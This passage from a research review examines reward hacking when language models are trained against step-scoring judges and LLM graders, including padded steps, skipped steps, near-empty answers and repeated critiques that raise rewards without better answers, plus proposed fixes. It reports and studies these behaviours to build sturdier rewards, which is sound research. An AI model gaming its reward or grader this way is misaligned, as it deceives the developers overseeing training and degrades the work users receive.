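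In TANGO, lowering the weight on the step scores reduces the pressure to write fewer steps, because TANGO normalises the two parts of the reward separately and applies the weight afterwards. The step-augmented reward mixes its two parts before normalisation, so the weight cancels out in groups where every solution gets the same verdict.

At least according to the formula, there was still pressure toward fewer steps early in training. In a group of five fully correct solutions, one with nine steps and four with ten, the first-step tokens of the nine-step solution get a step advantage of 19.0. At the initial weight of 0.1, this contributes 1.9, slightly more than the 1.8 that the only correct answer in a group of five gets from the outcome part. At the final weight of 0.001, it contributes only 0.02.

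TANGO's runs may also have been too short for a collapse. The policy trained for 200 updates in most experiments and 300 in the longest. If the batch size of 256 refers to problems, the policy produced 256,000 solutions in 200 updates. Rahman and colleagues' policy would have produced that many in about 63 updates.

Known answers offer less protection against step reduction. They prevent a wrong solution from earning the outcome reward, regardless of the judge's score, but a correct solution earns that reward whether it has one step or ten. They help more indirectly in TANGO, which uses them to train its judge.

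That judge starts as Qwen2.5-7B and trains for 40 updates before it begins to guide the policy. It earns a reward when its verdict on a solution agrees with the known answer, plus a format score with a weight of 0.8. The format score falls if the judge leaves out its reasons or its step numbers don't match those in the solution. The prompt also gives the number of steps and requires one label for each. If the judge follows these instructions, it can't assess just the opening of a solution packed into one step and treat the rest as further steps. It could still label that step carelessly, because its reward doesn't compare step labels with known ones.

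Zha and colleagues describe only one collapse, which was in the judge. Most of the policy's early solutions were wrong, so the judge quickly learned to label every solution "incorrect". Zha and colleagues prevented this by giving more weight to the rarer kind of solution, correct or incorrect. If the judge had also rejected most individual steps, the mean score would have been negative and the policy would have had an incentive to add steps.

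Zha and colleagues also tested a frozen judge, using a smaller Qwen model and a task in which the policy joins the last letters of a list of words. Accuracy stayed flat for the first 20 updates, which they attribute to inaccurate step labels. It then improved as the weight of the step scores fell, but ended lower than with GRPO without a judge. This is evidence that a poor frozen judge can hold back training. The experiment is a poor test of step reduction, because the prompt told the policy exactly how many steps to write.

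No published experiment isolates which difference between Rahman and colleagues' Global Step-Reward run and TANGO mattered. Repeating the Global Step-Reward run with only the weight changed, from a constant 0.2 to TANGO's schedule, would show whether the decay is enough to prevent step reduction. A second run could keep the weight at 0.2 and update the judge during training.

### Subtracting the mean only once

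A more direct remedy is to change how the mean enters the advantage. Instead of subtracting a baseline at every step, Cheng and colleagues switched to subtracting one once from each token's summed score. First-step tokens would then get the same advantage in the example's one-step and ten-step solutions, which are both fully correct. TANGO's scores would still slightly favour splitting from the second step onwards, because an extra step also lowers the scores of earlier steps, and the summed scores of tokens in later steps don't include that loss.

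*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical user interfaces, also subtracts the mean only once. It normalises the scores of all steps in the group together but does not add up the scores of later steps. Combined with TANGO's division by K, this method would still favour one-step solutions. Every token in the one-step solution would get +3.16 and every token in the ten-step solution −0.32. Dilution would be the right explanation here, because the small scores would no longer add up to 1.

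Dropping the division by K, as in the original *DeepSeekMath* rule, removes the preference for fewer steps in groups where every step is correct, because all the scores are then equal and every advantage is zero. But if the group contains an error, each extra correct step adds a positive amount to the sum, so the policy can again gain by writing more steps.

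## Repeated and missing steps when step scores are added up

In their abstract, Rahman and colleagues call their three patterns "unique to generative PRM-based RL", meaning training against judges that write text. Scalar process reward models, which return only a number for each step, provide a test of this claim. If a policy learns the same habits against a scalar model, the cause must lie at least partly in how the training program combines the step scores. For example, the policy that Cheng and colleagues trained against a scalar model ended up writing a single very long step. Other studies with scalar models found the opposite habit.

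### Easy steps repeated for a higher total

Gao, Xu and colleagues reported this in October 2024, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained the small model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with Proximal Policy Optimization. Leaving out the KL penalty, the total reward for a solution with K steps was

R = 5 · c + s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K

Here c is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, and sₖ is the scalar model's score for step k, between 0 and 1. To label the scalar model's training data, another language model continued each partial solution eight times. A step counted as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. A pointless remark after a sound opening therefore counts as correct, because the solution can still be completed.

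The policy learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. In one printed example, the problem is to find the tenth term of a sequence. The policy's steps include "Understand pattern" (score 0.98) and "Solve" (0.93), and near the end "Step nothing" (0.13). The total reward was 146.42. Even if 5 points of this came from a correct answer, the solution must have had at least 142 steps.

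The known answers did not prevent this because a correct answer adds 5 to the total, and so do six steps with scores near 0.9 or 39 steps as empty as "Step nothing". The policy solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before reinforcement learning and 11.2% after one pass through the training problems. With the ground-truth reward alone, it reached 30.6%. A KL coefficient of 0.1, a hundred times the one in the ScalePRM runs, did not prevent the decline either.

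Gao and colleagues also tried normalising the step scores as *DeepSeekMath* does. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes but only 12.4% after five, so normalisation only delayed the problem. This is consistent with the earlier derivation, which showed that extra correct steps still increase the reward under this rule whenever the group contains an error.

Two other common safeguards were tested on artificially padded solutions, without training a policy. One padded solution ended in lines such as "Step done.", another repeated a middle step, and a third repeated the final sentence. With a penalty deducted for each step, the first two still had much higher total scores than the original solution. Dividing the total by the number of steps worked better on those two, but with enough repetitions of the final sentence, the third scored higher than the original under both safeguards. A step penalty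 therefore works only if it is larger than the score a filler step receives.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the step rewards. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0)

A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing, so repeating it is useless. A step below the threshold costs something each time.

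The second, Delta, pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing because the ground-truth reward already covers it:

- rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1
- rₖ = sₖ for k = K − 1
- rₖ = 0 for k = K

When the program adds up these rewards from step k onwards, every score except the first cancels:

(sₖ − sₖ₊₁) + (sₖ₊₁ − sₖ₊₂) + … + (s_K₋₂ − s_K₋₁) + s_K₋₁ = sₖ

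The total for the whole solution is therefore s₁, which is at most 1 however many steps the policy writes.

As an invented example, take a four-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. The padded version has two filler steps, each scoring 0.95, after the second step, and the other scores stay the same. With a threshold of 0.75, the rewards are:

| Rule | Rewards, original | Total | Rewards, padded | Total |
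|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.95, 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 | 4.9 |
| Clip | 0, −0.05, 0, −0.15 | −0.2 | 0, −0.05, 0, 0, 0, −0.15 | −0.2 |
| Delta | 0.2, −0.1, 0.8, 0 | 0.9 | 0.2, −0.25, 0, 0.15, 0.8, 0 | 0.9 |

In training, both changes stopped the collapse. Accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with the two combined.

Once the exploit was gone, the step scores added little. Gao and colleagues compared the combined method with the ground-truth reward alone on six Qwen models. When each model gave its single most likely answer on MATH, the combined method scored between 0.4 points lower and 0.9 points higher. The gains were somewhat larger for answers sampled at random.

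Clip's formula also creates an incentive to leave out steps that the scalar model would score low, because no step can earn more than zero and omitting those steps avoids their deductions. The policy in *FAPO* skipped uncertain steps under a different rule. With Clip, the ground-truth reward counters this incentive, because a solution without its difficult steps is less likely to reach the right answer. Without known answers, Clip would give an empty solution the highest possible reward.

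### Potential-based reward shaping

The cancellation in Delta is closely related to a much older result about reward shaping. Developers often use reward shaping when a reward is rare, adding smaller rewards along the way. In an early case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward again and again, much as a policy can repeat an easy step for its score.

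Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which extra rewards are safe. A developer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state. In mathematical reasoning, a state is the problem together with the steps written so far. For moving from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ discounts later rewards and is usually 1 for language models. Over a whole solution the terms cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). If every finished solution has the same final potential, every solution to a problem receives the same total. The extra reward then cannot change which solution is best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any extra reward not of this form may make a worse policy optimal.

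Delta almost has this form. If the potential is −sₖ after step k and zero at both ends, the shaping rewards are −s₁, then s₁ − s₂, and so on to s_K₋₁, which add up to zero. Delta leaves out the initial −s₁ and gives each remaining reward one step early. This makes the total s₁ instead of zero, so a solution with a high-scoring first step keeps a small advantage.

This departure also makes Delta informative. Under exact shaping, the rewards from any point onwards add up to a number fixed by the text already written. If training credits each step with all later rewards, the shaping cannot on average favour one next step over another, though it may make the estimates less noisy. Under Delta, the credit for step k includes its own score, so a better step gets more credit.

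The effect of the remaining s₁ depends on the weights. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, s₁ could shift the total by at most 1, while a correct answer was worth 5, so a wrong solution could never outscore a correct one.

### Long, plausible solutions with wrong answers

The weights were less favourable in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, which Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026. They took about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions from many subjects and calculated, without training a policy, which solution to each question a combined reward would favour. Each step had a label of +1 or −1, and a correct final answer added 1.

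When the program adds up these labels, length easily outweighs correctness. A wrong solution with twelve steps labelled +1 gets 12, while a correct one with five such steps gets 6. Only 14% of the correct solutions in the dataset had the highest total for their question. Many of the others may have scored below longer correct solutions, which is less harmful. But about 30% of the solutions with the highest total were wrong, though some of these may have been for questions with no correct solution in the dataset.

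Delta raised the share of correct solutions with the highest total to 99%, but 28% of the wrong ones also ranked highest for their question. This can happen because, with labels of +1 and −1, the first step can shift the total by 2, which is more than the value of a correct answer. A wrong solution with an accepted first step gets 1, while a correct solution with a rejected first step gets 0. Here, too, part of the 28% may come from questions without any correct solution.

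Forbes and colleagues proposed two methods that removed all such cases from the dataset. The simpler one subtracts a solution's average step label from each of its labels. For labels of +1, +1, +1 and −1, the average is 0.5, so the rewards become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. These rewards add up to zero for a solution of any length, so only the final answer can make one solution's total higher than another's. The other method uses the known answers to lower the totals of wrong solutions to just below the total of the best correct one.

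These results show which solutions get higher rewards, but a policy also has to find those solutions during training. It is not yet known whether either method improves a trained policy.

### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Cheng and colleagues changed the rule more radically with PURE, a method that values a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum. Developers already used scalar models this way to choose the best of several finished solutions, and Cheng and colleagues argue that training should use the same criterion.

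Under the strict version of this rule, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

rₖ* = rₖ · exp(−rₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

As the temperature T approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1 and add up the weighted scores as usual.

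They illustrate the difference with a failed nine-step solution from training. The first three steps only plan the work, and the other six try to carry it out. The scores below follow from the credits they print for the sum, and the last row applies the strict minimum:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
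| Credit, sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit, minimum | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the step scores reinforces the planning steps and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. If the policy had stopped after the third step, its total would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54, and more planning steps would have raised it further. Policies trained this way learned to plan without solving. When asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which equals 12, one policy wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to use and never calculated anything.

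With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, training on the sum of the step scores collapsed at update 25, after only 12,800 solutions. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. When trained on the minimum step score instead, the policy reached 49.3% without any known answers, slightly above the 48.3% it reached with a ground-truth reward.

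Combining the minimum with known answers for a tenth of the problems gave the best average, 53.3%. For this model, nearly all of the gain from adding known answers came from AMC 2023, a small contest set where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. Two other Qwen models also did better with the known answers, so AMC 2023 is not the only evidence that they help.

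### Why the minimum only delays the problem

Without known answers, the minimum eventually failed too. At update 270, the reward from the scalar model rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the scalar model alone. They report the best saved version of each policy, so the 49.3% does not reflect this later decline. A developer without known answers would have trouble choosing when to stop training.

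The policy had learned to reply with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that their scalar model scores each step from the problem and the text so far. When it scores "Thank you.", its input doesn't show that the solution ends there, and the remark contains no error.

The minimum itself also favours such replies, because removing steps can never lower it if the remaining steps keep their scores. In the nine-step example, stopping after the third step would have raised the minimum from −0.70 to 0.75, a much larger gain than under the sum.

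One possible reason the minimum lasted so much longer is that the sum rewards each additional planning step, so a policy can drift gradually into planning without solving. Under the minimum, a longer plan brings no extra reward, and the policy gains only once it happens to write a reply that stops before its first mistake. A policy that nearly always writes full solutions would rarely sample such a reply early in training. Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

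The other exploit they list, the single long step, came from the baseline rather than the minimum. Their program split solutions into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. In the printed example, it calculates the length of a median in a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32 as √545, but the correct length is 30. The scalar model gave one score for the whole chain of reasoning, so its score could not show which step was wrong.

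Repetition also returned in one run in which Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the weight of the step scores doubled, even though they used known answers for a tenth of the problems. The first long, highly repetitive solutions with correct final answers appeared at update 361, and training collapsed by update 365. When the minimum step score is used, repeating a step is not penalized as long as it scores no lower than the worst one. The researchers tried giving these solutions no reward for their correct answers, but the policy began to repeat itself in slightly different words, which their repetition test did not detect.

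### Near-perfect scores with almost no correct answers

The rule for combining scores cannot be the whole explanation, because policies have also exploited scalar models when no program added up the scores. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME. The only reward came from a scalar process reward model. They used two such models in separate runs and turned the scores into a reward as each model's training suggested:

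| Scalar model | Reward for a solution | Reward after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | score of the last step | above 0.8 | at most 3–4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | lowest score of any step | 1.0 | 0% |

Against the Qwen model, the policy reached the maximum reward in fewer than 100 updates. It ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so its lowest score is high. The result closely resembles the "Thank you." replies under PURE and supports the argument that scoring by the minimum rewards saying as little as possible.

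The policy trained against the Skywork model wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To find out what had raised the reward, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword the policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, or 43%, and they attribute this share to style.

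The remaining 57% of the gain survived rewording, but it may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. The policy may have learned to choose content that looks convincing, such as more elaborate methods. Tiwari and colleagues do not report how rewording affected solutions written before training. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rewording lowered a larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that the effect on the trained policy's solutions was unusually large.

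The low accuracy is not very surprising, because AIME problems are very hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy therefore had little room to fall. The 2024 set has only 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one problem. The experiment shows clearly that the reward can rise without any gain in problem-solving, but the collapse under PURE is better evidence that such training destroys existing ability.

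### Tying the step scores to the chance of success

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changed what the scalar model predicts. Their method is called conditional reward modelling. For each step t, the model estimates h(t), the probability that the solution goes irreparably wrong at this step, given that it was still sound before. The reward for the step is

rₜ = log(1 − h(t))

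The product of the factors 1 − h(t) is the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct, so the sum of the rewards is the logarithm of this probability. If h is 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2 in a three-step solution, the estimated probability is 0.9 · 0.95 · 0.8 = 0.684, and the rewards add up to −0.38. Adding a harmless filler step with h = 0.01 lowers the total to −0.39. Padding therefore can't raise the total unless it lowers the model's h for other steps.

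Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from potential-based shaping, with the logarithm of the estimated probability as the potential. The 1999 guarantee offers little protection here because it preserves whichever policy is best under the original reward, and in their runs without known answers the original reward was zero for every solution. The final potential also differs between solutions, since it comes from the model's estimate of success. Each reward is at most zero, which prevents padding from increasing the total reward, but the policy can still gain by causing the model to misestimate h.

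In a comparison of several scalar reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained without known answers, reached 77.8% on MATH-500 with conditional reward modelling, 76.0% with PURE and 71.6% with an ordinary process reward model. When trained with the ordinary model, the policy filled its answers with repeated text, and its reward rose quickly while its accuracy fell.

A further test suggests that the form of the reward is not enough on its own. Zhang and colleagues applied the logarithm to the ordinary model's scores, so every step again earned at most zero. Solutions became very short, as expected from the formula, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 71.4%. They also kept the new model but used 1 − h(t) without the logarithm. All rewards were then positive, which should favour more steps if the program adds them up, yet solutions again became very short. The sign of the step rewards therefore does not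 always predict whether the number of steps will rise or fall.

### Which parts need a judge that writes text

Step inflation can occur without such a judge. Gao and colleagues observed it with a scalar model more than a year before the ScalePRM study. Both cases had the two conditions it requires, a reward that increases with additional accepted steps and a scoring model that accepts steps that contribute nothing. A sum of step scores increases with accepted steps for every solution. The share of correct steps, which Rahman and colleagues used, increases only when the solution contains a rejected step. This may be why their policy doubled its number of steps while the policy trained on the sum wrote well over a hundred.

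Subtracting an average once per step also led to step reduction with a scalar model, so a judge that writes text isn't required. In the ScalePRM case, however, the judge used its generated text to divide the single marked step into several parts of its own. A scalar model that returns one score for each marked step cannot do this.

The evidence for solution appending is thinner. None of these studies reports a policy that added a solved exercise to raise a scalar model's score. The closest case is an example of reward hacking from Zhang and colleagues. The policy begins a problem about residents who own rings, golf clubs and spades, then breaks off and repeatedly writes an unrelated question, "Find the values of f(x)", but never solves it.

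Whether an appended exercise could raise the reward from a scalar model depends on how the step scores are combined. Under a sum, each accepted step of the exercise adds to the total. If only the last step counts, as with the Skywork model, the exercise could replace a bad ending with a good one. Under a minimum, it cannot help, because the worst step of the real attempt still sets the value. Scalar models also may not reliably detect the change of subject. When Tiwari and colleagues paired solutions with unrelated questions, average scores fell by only 0.32 for the Qwen model and 0.20 for the larger Skywork model. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, appending also raised the self-certainty reward, even though no judge produced any text.

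The "correct" labels for the exercise could also sway the final Yes or No, but only with a judge that writes text. Scalar models have a separate weakness to "Thank you." replies, because they score each step without access to what follows. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a judge that writes text might fix this weakness. Such a judge receives the complete solution before it writes its first label, so it could write that the problem remains unsolved.

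The claim that all three patterns are unique to judges that write text is therefore too strong. A direct test would train one policy against a scalar model and another against a judge that writes text, using the same labelled data and the same rule for combining the step scores. None of these studies did this, and their policies, training algorithms and reward weights differ too much for a comparison between them to show the effect of the judge type.

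## Exploits of language-model judges in other tasks

Step inflation has counterparts in tasks without mathematical steps, because other rewards can also grow with the amount a policy writes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which the policy being trained is itself a judge. It reads a question and two answers, critiques both and names the better one. With only two options, it can easily pick the right answer for a bad reason. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong commercial model, wrote flawed critiques for 26% of its correct choices. The researchers therefore added a reward for critiques that match those written by people.

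### Too many critiques, then repeated ones

To compare two critiques, a scorer (the language model GPT-5-mini) counts the arguments in each. If the human critique contains H arguments, the policy's contains G, and M of them match, then

recall = M / H,  precision = M / G,  F1 = 2M / (G + H)

The first version of the reward used recall. Since G does not appear in that formula, an extra critique can raise the reward but never lower it. The policy learned to write too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse as the training reward rose.

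Adding critiques to raise recall is a form of inflation, and it works under weaker conditions than step inflation in mathematics. An extra step helps only if the judge accepts it, but recall does not penalize wrong critiques, so the policy can gain by adding more critiques even if the scorer makes no mistakes.

Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which falls when a policy adds unmatched arguments. Suppose the human critique makes two arguments. A policy that writes two and matches one scores 0.5 on both recall and F1. If it writes ten and matches both, recall rises to 1 but F1 falls to 0.33.

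In the final reward, an invalid format earns −1, a wrong choice earns 0, and a right choice earns 1, plus a bonus λ of at most 1 if F1 is above 0.5. A policy that matches every human argument therefore keeps the bonus as long as it writes fewer than three times as many arguments as the human did, so the reward limits inflation but does not penalize it below that threshold.

In longer runs, the policy learned another exploit, which was to repeat identical critiques. Responses became extremely long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct choices fell. This is also inflation, much like repeating easy steps to raise a sum of step scores.

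Repeating an argument raises F1 only if the scorer wrongly counts the copies as new matches, so F1 alone does not explain the repetition. F1 stays the same if the scorer counts copies once, and falls if it counts them as unmatched arguments. For example, a critique with three arguments, one of which matches one of two human arguments, has an F1 of 0.4 and gets no bonus. If the scorer wrongly matches a copy to the second human argument, F1 rises to 0.67 and the policy gets the bonus.

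The error may also have come from MetaRM, a scalar model that predicts the reward for examples without a human critique, which made up 78% of the main training set. MetaRM returns a number without counting arguments, and the researchers do not report which of the two scorers the policy exploited.

The bonus can never give a wrong choice a higher reward than a right one, but group normalisation still magnifies the bonus. If all eight responses in a group choose correctly and only one gets the bonus, that response has an advantage of 2.65, whatever the value of λ. A response that is the only correct one of eight has the same advantage. The model could therefore learn repetition from easy comparisons, which may be why accuracy fell despite the limit on the bonus.

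To fix the problem, Wang and colleagues changed the scorer's instructions. The scorer now first checks whether a critique makes the same point several times. If it does, the scorer returns 0 for recall, precision and F1, and the policy loses its bonus. MetaRM trains on these scores throughout the run, so it can learn to apply the same rule to examples without human critiques.

They do not publish a comparison with and without the check. A policy might still evade it by rewording its critiques, as one policy trained with PURE did to evade a repetition test. In the final experiments, rewarding critiques raised accuracy on held-out comparisons to 73.8%, from 71.3% when only the choice counted toward the reward.

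### Judges that accept near-empty answers

When a training run collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered an exploit that does not involve counting, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions from many subjects. The reward was the verdict of the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared each response with a known correct answer.

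During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy moved sharply away from the reference model. A KL coefficient of 0.01, ten times that of the ScalePRM runs, did not prevent this collapse. The trained policy answered 94% of 5,000 new questions with the same short heading, which announced a solution, and wrote nothing after it. The judge accepted about 90% of the policy's responses.

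This exploit differs from step inflation and solution appending, and it differs from step reduction because it leaves no reasoning at all. The policy probably found it easily, since ordinary solutions often begin with a similar phrase and the policy only had to stop writing sooner. The same heading works for every question, as the matrix exercise did in solution appending.

Cheng and colleagues suggested that a judge that writes text might reject similar replies, such as "Thank you." This collapse shows that a judge can fail even when it has both the complete solution and the correct answer.

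Zhao and colleagues then tested judges on ten near-empty responses across five sets of questions. Every acceptance was a false positive, since none of the responses contained an answer:

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
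| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 160,000 graded responses | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on the same data plus 20,000 near-empty responses | 0.1% | 2.9% |

For the last judge, the researchers took solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it No. None of the ten test responses appeared in this data. This judge agreed with human graders about as well as the one trained without the extra examples. Most of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B came from either the 160,000 ordinary examples or the fine-tuned judges' different prompt. The extra examples mainly reduced the worst cases. These rates come from ten fixed responses, not from training a policy.

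Larger judges did not reliably produce fewer false positives. The Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low false-positive rates and good agreement, but the false-positive rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge tends to solve the problem itself and then compare the known answer with its own solution instead of the policy's response. When they removed the question from the prompt, the 72-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on competition mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions.

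As in the explanation for solution appending, the judge would correctly evaluate the wrong text. The remedy does not work for ScalePRM, because its judge has no answer key and therefore needs to see the question.

Asking for written reasoning did not reliably help either. When Qwen2.5-7B explained its comparison and took a majority vote over five attempts, its false-positive rate on grade-school mathematics rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

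### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. A program first compared each answer with the known one, and a judge assessed only the answers that the program rejected. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of the correct ones on average because of differences in notation.

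With an untrained judge of 1.5 billion parameters, this combination raised the policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks to 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the program alone. After the researchers fine-tuned the judge, it recognised 62% of the correct answers in a fixed set, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But the best policy trained with the fine-tuned judge reached only 55.6%.

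To find out why, they had GPT-4o regrade responses to 1,000 training problems at regular intervals. After about 450 updates, the training reward jumped but GPT-4o's grades did not, and the grades later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with either a single character or a long string of meaningless text. Neither exploit involves adding a solved problem or changing the number of steps. A minimum length would stop only the single-character answers.

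Fine-tuning made the judge more vulnerable to five of the six kinds of artificial attack that the study highlights. The success rate of misleading opening phrases, for example, rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The success rate of meaningless text fell from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet the policy exploited such text in training. A judge's error rate on fixed attacks therefore does not show which attacks a policy will find. The judge without fine-tuning was also vulnerable in these tests, but the policy trained against it showed no reward hacking. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the exploits.

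The fine-tuning may not be the only cause, because the researchers also added the original question to the prompt for their fine-tuned judges. Tests by Zhao and colleagues suggest that this change alone can increase false positives.

Another fine-tuned judge, xVerify-3B, outputs only a verdict. It accepted at most 1.1% of responses in any of the six kinds of attack, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations: the judge writes no reasoning that an attack could influence, and its training concentrates on telling right from wrong answers. The second seems more important, because the judge used by Zhao and colleagues and the ORM in ScalePRM also returned binary verdicts, and both of those runs collapsed.

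### Error rates of newer judges

The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) reports that judges still tend to accept too much. In one result it cites, a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of incorrect solutions on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some judges are too strict instead. AceMath-7B-RM, a scalar model, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

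The review also covers attacks that add a few tokens to a response. Realistic additions produced false-positive rates of 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama, and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma. These attacks place text in the same position as solution appending does, but the added text does not solve anything.

Using several judges may help less than expected, because they often make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine frontier judges together provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

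*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared newer judges on medical and science answers. Each judge decided whether an answer met a list of written criteria, and the reference was the majority decision of three stronger models. GPT-5 gave credit wrongly in 4.4% of its medical decisions and 4.1% of its science decisions. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 10.3% and 19.8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, although newer than GPT-4o-mini, had higher rates of 37.1% and 31.0%. These were ordinary answers, so the results do not show how newer judges handle near-empty ones.

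### Hacking of rubric-based rewards

A list of criteria of this kind is called a rubric. Developers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where an answer can be good in several ways and no program can check it. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, all criteria had positive weights, so the reward was

r = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. The denominator depends only on the rubric, just as the denominator of recall depends only on the human critique. Adding text can therefore raise the reward by meeting another criterion, and a false or irrelevant remark costs nothing unless it changes the judge's decision on a criterion.

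The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two domains, medicine and science, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 updates, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check responses to 300 test prompts. They then calculated how many of the newly credited criteria, by weight, all three models rejected:

| Judge in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
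| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off, which is clear evidence of reward hacking. Part of the rise in wrongly credited criteria could still have come from real improvements running out, which would leave a larger share of mistakes among the new credits. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrongly credited criteria under GPT-4o-mini, so the problem was not limited to small policies.

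In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the response met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related claim. The policy gains from the judge's lenient reading of each criterion, which makes this exploit different from step inflation and solution appending. The proportions barely changed during training and were similar for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes. The policy therefore seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more often rather than found new ones.

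The second problem came from the rubrics themselves, and a stronger judge did not solve it. Even when that judge was used in training, models that used the rubric preferred the trained policy's responses, while models that judged overall quality without it preferred the original model's. The trained policy covered more of the requested content, but its responses became less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to longer responses with more claims, though their evidence is correlational. This inflation, like the excess critiques under recall, can occur even when the judge applies the criteria correctly.

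They also found a way to detect stalled progress without the three expensive models. The method takes answers written with the rubric in the prompt and compares the probability the policy assigns to them with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it.

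### A judge with a known bias

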